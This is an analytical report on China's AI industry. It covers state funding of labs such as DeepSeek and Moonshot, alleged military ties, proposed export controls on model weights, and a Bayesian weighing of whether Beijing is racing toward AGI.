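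The Institute for Progress forecast in October that China's total would reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. The forecast included 2.8 million rented abroad and came before the November rule on remote access. If rentals stayed at 1 million instead, the total would be 7 million, and if they stopped, 6 million. In either case China would have more compute than in 2026 if domestic production and smuggling grow as the Institute expects.

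## How much does the Chinese state support and direct the labs?

The Chinese state gives AI labs a lot of help, and during 2026 it became a much larger investor in the best-known ones. There is less evidence that it directs their research. Founders still hold majority stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot. The state has intervened most clearly in researchers' travel, the content of chatbots' answers and the use of Chinese chips.

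### Investment funds

The central government's main fund for AI companies is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which it launched in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). In October 2026 Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, announced that the fund had made its first investments (Caixin, *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家*, 2026). He did not say which companies had received money or how much, according to an article on the Chinese portal Sina.

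DeepSeek is the best-documented case. The fund put about $150 million into the company's first outside funding round in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, which reprints the Wall Street Journal. The fund had earlier planned to lead the round. In May, Fortune (2026) repeated reports that a different state fund, which finances chipmakers, would lead it.

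State-owned companies then joined the second round in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported the details, and the Chinese news site Ifeng relayed the main figures.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Implied state money | about 1 billion yuan | about 28 billion yuan |
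| Part from the national AI fund | about 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

The AI fund has therefore spent about 2 billion yuan on DeepSeek, or 3% of its announced size. Most of the state money came from companies and financial institutions such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, which put in 2 to 8 billion yuan each. Company registration records confirm that China Mobile and China Telecom took part, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The amounts still depend on The Information's sources.

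This money bought shares, so it is a subsidy only if the state investors accepted worse terms than private ones. Tencent, a private company, invested 10 billion yuan in each round. An investor that supplies 27% of a funding round gets 27% of the shares sold in that round, which are only part of the company. The June round raised $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, so the new investors bought at most 15% of DeepSeek, and the state's 2% of that money bought about 0.3%. WireScreen, a firm that analyses Chinese corporate records, put the AI fund's stake at 0.28% in *Built and Owned* (2026).

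State money is harder to see at Moonshot, whose 13 direct shareholders include no government body. WireScreen followed each shareholder back to its own investors and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%, including 7.4% for the national pension fund. Analysts calculate such indirect stakes by multiplication:

indirect stake = investor's share of the fund × fund's share of the lab

China Daily reported in May 2026 that a Beijing AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile had all invested in Moonshot (Cheng, 2026). Government bodies hold 4.9% of Z.ai, and Tsinghua University holds 3.5%. If a city owns 40% of a fund that owns 10% of a lab, the city indirectly owns 4% of the lab, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes.

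Cities also compete to attract AI companies. In early 2025 Huafa Group, which belongs to the city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan ($69 million) in Z.ai. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* reports that a Hangzhou city fund had joined a separate 1-billion-yuan round the same month.

An announced total can be a poor guide to state support, as Guangzhou's fund of April 2026 shows. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* reports that the city and its districts may supply at most 40% of the 20 billion yuan and must attract the rest from other investors. The fund has to earn at least 4% a year. It begins with three smaller funds of 0.5 to 3 billion yuan each, so the first stage might involve as little as 1.5 billion.

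Adding up announcements can also count the same money twice. In one week of June 2026, National Business Daily listed new state-backed funds in Beijing (22 billion yuan), Shenzhen (1.5 billion), Wuhan, Xiamen and elsewhere. Part of the money for Wuhan's AI fund came from an existing provincial fund for humanoid robots, so adding the two funds together would count that part twice. Beijing's fund covers advanced industry in general and has a 15-year life, so only some of its money will go to AI, and slowly.

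The state took on this role partly because foreign investors withdrew. Their share of the value of Chinese venture-capital deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. She writes that money is now entering AI faster than the industry can absorb it, and that the government also used state capital to build its solar-panel and electric-car industries. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years.

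Chips have received far more central government money than models. The government announced 139 billion yuan for the first phase of its chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. It added 204 billion for a second phase and 340 billion for a third in 2024. The total, 683 billion yuan, is 11 times the size of the AI fund. MERICS considers the results mixed, because the fund helped to build SMIC but another high-profile project, the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup, collapsed. AI labs benefit only indirectly, when they can buy more or better Chinese chips.

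### Subsidised compute, state laboratories and cheap power

Local governments give start-ups vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. MERICS found in 2025 that these usually paid for 20 to 50% of the bill. Shenzhen, the most generous city, offered up to 500 million yuan a year in total to its companies. If the vouchers covered half of each bill, that would support rentals worth 1 billion yuan, or about $138 million. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, this would keep about 8,000 chips running all year, which is a lot for one start-up but not much when shared among all the start-ups in the city.

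Vouchers lower the price a company pays but do not increase the supply of advanced chips, so in a shortage they mainly change who gets the chips. The central government also wants to pool public and private data centres in a national computing network. MERICS cites an estimate that up to 80% of newly built computing resources stood idle after local governments and companies rushed to invest.

State laboratories contribute research and trained people. Recorded Future counted papers at the NeurIPS conference from 2021 to 2024:

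| Institution | Type | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | 643 |
| Peking University | University | 458 |
| Huawei | Private company | 228 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-affiliated laboratory | 141 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | 118 |

The universities are public too, so the state pays for much more AI research than the laboratories produce. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua's computer-science department.

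Government purchasing probably matters less to the frontier labs. *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research institute RAND, lists local procurement as a policy tool for drones and "smart city" systems but not for general-purpose models. Cheap power and land help data-centre operators, especially inland. But electricity was a small part of the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, so even free power would have saved little.

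### The plans behind the money

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for companies, universities and government to work together. It predates today's chatbots and prioritises AI in general, so it is weak evidence of a decision to back large language models.

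In 2024 the government announced AI Plus, an initiative to use AI in manufacturing, medicine, education and other fields. The initiative is part of the current five-year plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026. In the plan, the government also promises open-source AI ecosystems and clusters of AI computers coordinated with the power grid, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. The industry minister told legislators that using AI in manufacturing was mandatory.

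Readers disagree about how ambitious the five-year plan is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the government's promise of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other fields. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary, finds the tone on AI remarkably subdued. Ministries and provinces write their own programmes and budgets based on the priorities in a five-year plan, so an analyst can learn more about actual support from those budgets than from the plan's wording.

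Official targets are also easy to reach when the industry is defined broadly. RAND reported that Beijing wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030, but according to Wei, the core AI industry already exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan (roughly $170 billion) in 2025. Either the industry passed the target five years early or the two figures measure different things.

### What helps and what is wasted

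RAND concluded in June 2025 that state support for research, talent, subsidised compute and applications would probably speed up Chinese AI. It credited most of the growth to private companies and considered the official allocation of AI chips among firms inefficient. It expected American export controls to limit the labs however much Beijing spent. The study predates the state's large investments in DeepSeek by a year, so its description of a mainly private industry needs updating.

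Self-reliance can conflict with fast progress. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that China could control independently. By RAND's count, fewer than ten models had been trained on Huawei hardware at the time. A lab that moves its work to Huawei's chips is less exposed to future sanctions, but its engineers must spend months on problems that Nvidia has already solved. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed.

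MERICS is more sceptical of state direction than RAND is. It argues that some of the most disruptive companies, such as DeepSeek, began with few state connections, and that attempts to make firms serve nationalist goals rarely succeed. DeepSeek has since taken state money, so its next few years will test that argument.

### Open weights as state policy

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China make the strongest case that state support serves a strategy abroad. In their report of 20 November 2026, they conclude that Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. They write that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help leading developers bear heavy losses while charging very low prices. They also cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence",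 and researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports as a way to bind users to Chinese technology. Once customers depend on the models, developers can charge more. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

China's open-weight models have spread. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

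The committees were arguing for a policy. Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. When they opened the investigation in April, their chairmen already wrote that American users were importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The findings may still be true, but an intelligence assessment would have to test them against other explanations.

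Companies may instead have chosen open weights for their own reasons, and the state then adopted the practice. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. A lab with few customers and too few chips to serve them can win users by letting them run the model themselves. The government had supported open-source software for years to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but in August 2023 it restricted access to the model-sharing site Hugging Face (MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*). This suggests that it was not then planning to spread Chinese models through the site.

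The claim about losses also fits less well before DeepSeek's June funding round, when Beijing's money cannot have paid for much of the company's low pricing, although subsidised compute might have helped. Even in that round, state investors supplied only 2%, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, with about $3 billion. The evidence better supports the view that the state adopted open weights as policy than the view that it designed the practice. Dated official instructions to a lab to publish a particular model, or to sell it below cost, would support the committees' stronger claim.

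### Means of control

A shareholder can direct a company if it has enough votes, a board seat or a veto. Liang holds 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese company, by WireScreen's calculation. Most outside investors in the June round put their money into a partnership that he manages, and they have no votes and must keep their stakes for five years. The national AI fund instead invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to a Reuters report cited in The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

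With 0.28% of the shares, the fund could not win an ordinary vote against Liang. Its special terms may still give it information that other investors lack, and a private agreement could give it a veto. The shareholder agreement would show whether it has either. Corporate filings are less helpful because they cover only the mainland Chinese company and do not reveal side agreements or people who hold shares for someone else.

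The Communist Party has another channel into the labs through company Party organisations, which its constitution requires in any company with at least three Party members. These organisations can pass on official priorities, but their existence does not show that they choose a lab's research projects. Of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI whom The Wire China profiled in February 2025, seven were Party members, only one of them a chief executive. Minutes of Party meetings at a lab would be much better evidence of influence than a list of members.

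Chinese law also gives the state power over every lab, whoever owns it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over American customers' data if Beijing asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The risk is serious for customers who send data to a company's servers in China, but much smaller for those who run a downloaded model on their own machines, because the developer does not receive their data. Only a record of an actual request would show what the state has demanded under this law.

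Travel rules are a more direct form of control. In 2025 MERICS noted reports that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely, and by May 2026 Bloomberg's sources described a permission system that reached other private companies. Officials who decide whether a researcher may attend a conference abroad can affect careers and collaboration without the state owning a share in the company. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so copies of the instructions would help confirm them.

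The government also controls which models companies may offer to the public in China. Developers of public chatbots must register them and follow censorship rules. Recorded Future judged that these requirements probably slow public products but do not impede frontier research, because a lab can train and test a model privately before seeking approval. The system also helps the labs by keeping leading American chatbots out of the Chinese market.

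China's leaders have pushed labs to use domestic hardware but have not applied similar pressure on training methods such as distillation, according to the April 2026 *China Bulletin* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Officials appear to leave most technical choices other than chips to the labs.

### Links with the military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, wants this technology. Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and autonomous systems. It is harder to tell which companies knowingly help the PLA, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

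#### Z.ai

The allegations against Z.ai are the most specific. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI research, which the company calls a baseless charge. In November 2026 the House select committee reported that people connected with a PLA hacking unit had repeatedly visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*. Seyfferth (2026), in *Bloomberg*, separately found that four of the company's founders had worked on a project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, links to Chinese intelligence.

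Together these reports make some relationship with the security services plausible, but a visit and past research funding do not establish what Z.ai supplied or whether it has a current military contract. The FBI has listed a Z.ai model among several used by Artex, a hacking tool suspected in attacks on American government networks. That is weak evidence against the company, because hackers could have downloaded the model without its knowledge. A contract, payment record or message about a custom model would be far stronger evidence.

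#### DeepSeek

A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations, and that it had provided technical services to military research institutes. Reuters could not verify this.

The mentions are good evidence that military bodies wanted DeepSeek's models, but those bodies might have bought the models from another supplier or asked for a server able to run the free version. The allegation of technical services matters more, and analysts could test it by checking whether DeepSeek or one of its affiliates is the seller in the contracts.

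#### Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba denied it. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The law behind that list also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", so a listing does not require proof that a company sold anything to the PLA.

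Alibaba is a large cloud provider and could serve military customers without involving the researchers who build Qwen. The memo reportedly drew on declassified intelligence, which may be strong, but outsiders have only the memo's conclusion. The agencies would need to establish what service Alibaba provided, to which military unit and when, and whether Qwen played any part.

### Total spending, priority compute and a possible secret project

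Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable total for state spending on AI. In May 2025 Recorded Future estimated, with low confidence, that the central government spent several billion dollars a year on AI research. It also estimated that government-guided funds invested about $16 billion a year. The $16 billion includes private money and is based on a broad definition of AI companies, so frontier labs received only part of it. Even the full amount is far less than the $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

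To get from an announcement to the public money that reaches labs, an analyst would need four numbers:

public money reaching labs = announced size × public share × share paid in × share invested in labs

At most 8 billion of the 20 billion yuan in Guangzhou's fund comes from the city and its districts. If they paid in half of that and the fund invested a tenth of that money in model developers, the labs would receive 400 million yuan of government money, or 2% of the headline figure. State-owned companies might add more as some of the fund's other investors. Audited fund accounts that list each payment, and the accounts of companies such as China Mobile, would replace most of these guesses with actual figures.

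It is also unclear whether Beijing reserves computing power for favoured labs. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November 2026 release, and one source told Reuters that American limits on overseas rentals could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). Such delays would be less likely if either lab had a large state reserve to draw on. Z.ai also seems to buy computing power commercially. Tesari, a private intelligence firm, found close ties between Z.ai and Capital Online, a Chinese cloud company whose chips are mostly from Nvidia.

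DeepSeek may be in a better position. Its planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would use half of Huawei's expected output of that chip in 2026. The investors in its October round included the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, along with China Mobile and China Telecom. Those shareholders have a commercial reason to help DeepSeek obtain chips and data-centre space even without an order from Beijing. Huawei's delivery records would help to show whether DeepSeek was favoured for commercial reasons or on state orders. If it received chips before customers who had ordered earlier and offered more, the agencies could look for an official instruction.

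A secret state project to build frontier models is possible, but the published evidence does not point to one. Public conference papers show little sign of a large effort in the defence industry. For example, a research academy of the state missile-maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation had only nine papers at NeurIPS in four years. This is weak evidence, because a secret team would avoid publishing. A project that aimed only to match released Chinese models might need a few thousand good chips and could fit inside an ordinary data centre.

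A project meant to overtake the American labs would be harder to hide. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 Hopper chips would draw about 150 megawatts. Analysts could look for the power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images. They could also check whether several senior researchers had left the known labs around the same time without taking a publicly known job. Large chip deliveries to a military institute, or testimony from an engineer who had worked there, would be stronger evidence than either of these signs alone.

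## What do China's leaders want from AI?

In public, China's leaders mostly describe AI as a technology for factories, hospitals and government services, which should run on Chinese hardware and stay under political control. President Xi Jinping's main AI speech of 2026 does not mention AGI. A national race to AGI therefore looks less likely than not, but leaders who were racing would have good reasons to say much the same things. Since July 2026 Beijing has been preparing legal means to keep China's best models in the country, and analysts disagree about why.

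### Four explanations

Many China specialists think the country's leaders want to spread useful AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Kyle Chan took this view in his April testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He pointed out that AI Plus and the other national programmes focus on applications, and that China's factories give it an advantage in robots and other physical uses of AI. The only Chinese effort he compared to the Manhattan Project is in chips. The Greek news site Enikos, retelling a New York Times report, says the leaders also want robots to take over work as people retire, because China's population is shrinking and ageing.

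Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a major state investment in an AGI project. Their article predates Kimi K3 and the state's large investments in DeepSeek, so the advisers may have changed their minds.

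On the second view, China is racing for AGI, openly or in secret. Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that openly pursuing AGI is already policy. Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local initiatives since 2020, and the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 tied AGI-related targets to national modernisation. Jamestown also argues that frontier breakthroughs and widespread use reinforce each other. If so, a campaign to put AI in factories is not evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI. American labs also speak of a race with China, but they have a commercial interest in doing so and cite the race when asking for energy infrastructure and lighter regulation.

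CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) falls between these views. It finds AGI "moving up the priority list" in Beijing, though AGI does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never.

A third possibility is that the leaders mean to follow closely, let American companies pay for the expensive discoveries and copy what works. Such a plan would make sense if, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues, AI has no finish line and competitors would replicate AGI, just as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. But the paper puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months, much less than most estimates from 2026. China would also need to see what American labs have built, and those labs now keep some of their strongest models from the public.

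The fourth explanation puts self-reliance and the security of Communist Party rule first. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, holds a version of this view. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) quotes him as saying that Beijing's approach to AI safety is adversarial, not humanitarian. *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (Brookings, 2026), a discussion with Chan and R. David Edelman, emphasizes Chinese policymakers' strong incentives to build a chip supply chain that needs no foreign parts.

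The leaders could want all of these things at once, and CNAS concludes that China's approach is a messy mix. The explanations differ on what the leaders would do when these aims conflict.

| Main aim | Likely use of 100,000 good chips | Likely treatment of the best models' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI through the economy | Share them among companies that serve customers | Publish or sell them widely |
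| Race for AGI | Give most of them to one or two training projects | Keep them secret |
| Follow closely | Keep several labs ready to match the next American model | Publish them while China is behind |
| Self-reliance and control | Favour Chinese chips even where they work less well | Decide case by case who may have them |

*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why American AI had not already destabilised US-China relations. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and listened to what American labs say about AI transforming the economy, he would find even a slim American lead nearly intolerable. Perhaps Xi does not believe the labs, or perhaps he thinks China can catch up in time. If Xi came to believe them, Chinese policy could change quickly even if his wider aims stayed the same.

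### What Xi and his ministers have said

Xi's keynote speech at the World AI Conference (2026), given in Shanghai on 17 July, is the fullest public statement of what China's leaders want from AI. Xi encouraged open source and the use of AI in all sectors, and asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He said AI must always remain under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American export controls.

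Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, that this is Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. She is not sure he means the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech treated preserving human judgement and power as part of human control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind, and take it more seriously now that the models are near the frontier.

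Xi was speaking partly to developing countries that he wanted to join a new Chinese-led AI organisation, so he had reason to stress sharing and cooperation. His remarks to officials at home are a useful check on that message, but they come mainly from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, and outsiders see only summaries of those sessions.

The first study session of 2026 was about industries of the future. TV Azteca's *Xi Jinping otorga gran importancia a la modernización científica y tecnológica* (2026) reports that Xi told members that technological breakthroughs would largely determine how fast and how far these industries grow. On 9 February he visited a technology park outside Beijing and said that China's modernisation depends mainly on scientific and technological self-reliance. According to Enikos, he also told his audience to make full use of the country's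 ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. On 30 July the Politburo set economic policy for the rest of the year and called for more work on AI Plus, a "smart economy" and better AI governance, according to the Chinese portal Sina. In October Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's highest leaders, spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI.

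China's leaders thus say much the same thing at home and abroad. This is mild evidence for the first explanation, because ministries and provinces act on what leaders tell them. A leader who wanted AGI above all would have to tell someone, though he could do so in a secret document.

Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), which includes a translation of a minister's article, lists the AI Plus plan's six fields: science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The science field comes closest to what AGI labs want, because it includes models for scientific discovery and automated research. The other five are mostly about applying AI.

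#### The minister of state security

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service, published the translated article in an official magazine on 13 September. He calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". In one passage on policy, he tells officials to mobilise resources nationwide, pursue self-reliance and focus on applications, with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement. That passage could be cited in support of almost any of the four explanations.

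According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, his list of dangers starts with "public-opinion wars" by hostile forces, followed by threats such as espionage and AI that finds flaws in software. He also warns that countries ahead in AI may use national security to justify technology controls. Dima reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to China's cybersecurity. The spy chief also wrote that the state with better algorithms for finding targets can gain the initiative in war.

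The article strongly suggests that the security service worries about political control and foreign models. It is weaker evidence of what Xi wants most, because a minister of state security will write about threats whatever the leadership's main goal is.

#### What "AGI" means in Chinese documents

Jamestown's case depends partly on how often Chinese policies mention AGI, but the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chan examined the term in his newsletter, High Capacity, and found that a Beijing city policy on "general-purpose AI" offers the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications, and does not describe a radical change in society. An analyst can test such a document by replacing the term with "AI". If the instructions still make sense and no target changes, the term is little evidence of an AGI programme.

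Heads of Chinese labs use "AGI" in the American sense. Chan notes that many of them, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speak openly about pursuing it. Their aims are not the government's, but Beijing could build on their teams if it changed course. Even those who want AGI disagree about how to reach it. American Affairs describes a school of thought, reflected in the current five-year plan, which holds that larger language models will not lead to AGI but that robots learning from the physical world might. The government could therefore be funding robots either to improve factories or to pursue AGI.

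### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

In May, Trump and Xi discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, they created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a line of communication for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said they had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". The term is just another name for AI, so its use isn't evidence that either leader is planning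 for machines that surpass people.

The two sides described the November meeting differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Until Beijing confirms the military commitment, an assessment should attribute it only to the American side.

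None of the published terms limits how capable either country's models may become, and Beijing has shown little interest in slowing down. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards and called for coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual aimed at China. This rejection is weak evidence of Beijing's views on AGI, because Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which any Chinese government would have opposed.

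### Limits on foreign access to the best models

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says they also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the matter more urgent.

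A formal proposal followed on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries suggested adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of these conditions:

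- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The second condition would cover Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would be too small to meet it. The compute threshold is about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro and more than five times the highest estimate given earlier for Kimi K3. The ministries evidently expect much larger training runs, as would anyone who has followed the industry.

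The proposal would give companies broad freedom to release open-weight models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies could get an automatic licence to release new open-source technology. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes this licence as "immediate approval upon filing". Foreigners could keep using restricted models over the internet, but a company would need permission to install one on servers abroad.

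Little of this is in force. The public consultation ended in November, and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as settled. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing a model's weights for use abroad. The government can therefore already record who receives which technology.

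Officials say they want to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues instead that Beijing is looking for new ways to put pressure on other countries because they are reducing their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The same package of rules also covers solar equipment and tunnel-boring machines. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is not shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. None of these explanations depends on China racing to build AGI.

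Chinese agencies also seem to disagree about open-source AI. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body is drafting rules for how developers release open models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. She says labs also have a commercial reason to stop publishing weights, because larger models cost more to train and labs need the revenue.

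### Weighing the explanations

The usual method is to list the evidence and ask how likely each item would be if each explanation were true. An item that is equally likely under every explanation does not help to choose between them, so the analyst discards it. The ratings below are rough judgements for illustration.

| Evidence | Spread AI | Race for AGI | Follow closely | Self-reliance and control |
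|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi says AI must stay under human control | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| China agrees to an incident channel | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| China invests heavily in its own chips | Likely | Likely | Likely | Very likely |
| Leaders repeatedly tell officials to apply AI | Very likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Officials discourage purchases of better American chips | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely |
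| Labs still publish most of their best weights | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Ministries propose licences for exporting frontier weights | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |

The first two rows don't help decide between the explanations, and the third and fourth help only a little. The fifth, Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases, is more useful. The limits fit a goal of self-reliance much better than a rush to build AGI, because a government in a hurry to build AGI would want every good chip it could get.

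The last row can show how an update works. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that China is racing for AGI, and divides the other 80% among the remaining explanations. Each probability is multiplied by the chance of seeing the export proposal if that explanation were true:

| Main aim | Probability before | Chance of the export proposal | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
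| Spread AI through the economy | 50% | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Race for AGI | 20% | 60% | 12% | 33% |
| Follow closely | 10% | 30% | 3% | 8% |
| Self-reliance and control | 20% | 55% | 11% | 31% |

The products add up to 36%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The proposal is twice as likely under a race (60%) as under the other explanations on average (30%), so the probability of a race rises from 20% to 12 ÷ 36, or about 33%. On the intelligence community's scale, a race is still "unlikely". The probability of the self-reliance and control explanation rises almost as much, which an analyst who compared a race only with its absence would miss.

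The continued release of model weights is evidence against a race. If it is half as likely under a race as otherwise, it lowers the probability of a race from 33% back to 20%. The pieces of evidence can be considered in any order, but they must be independent, so ten articles based on the same Reuters report count as one piece.

#### Why statements, secrecy and chip spending reveal so little

Public statements are weak evidence of leaders' aims, because leaders with different aims have reasons to say the same things. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Xi is secretly racing to build AGI, and that he would be 80% likely to stress practical applications if he were racing and 90% likely if he were not. Hearing him stress them should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 18%. A speech promising AGI by a set date would also be ambiguous, because he might want to encourage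 investors or impress other governments.

Secrecy is just as hard to interpret, because China's leaders keep most of their deliberations secret, including on subjects unrelated to AI. A closed meeting is therefore no sign of an AGI project. The lack of any visible project is slightly more informative. If foreign analysts had a 30% chance of detecting a secret project, finding none would reduce the probability that China is racing to AGI from 20% to 15%. A higher chance of detection would make that reduction larger.

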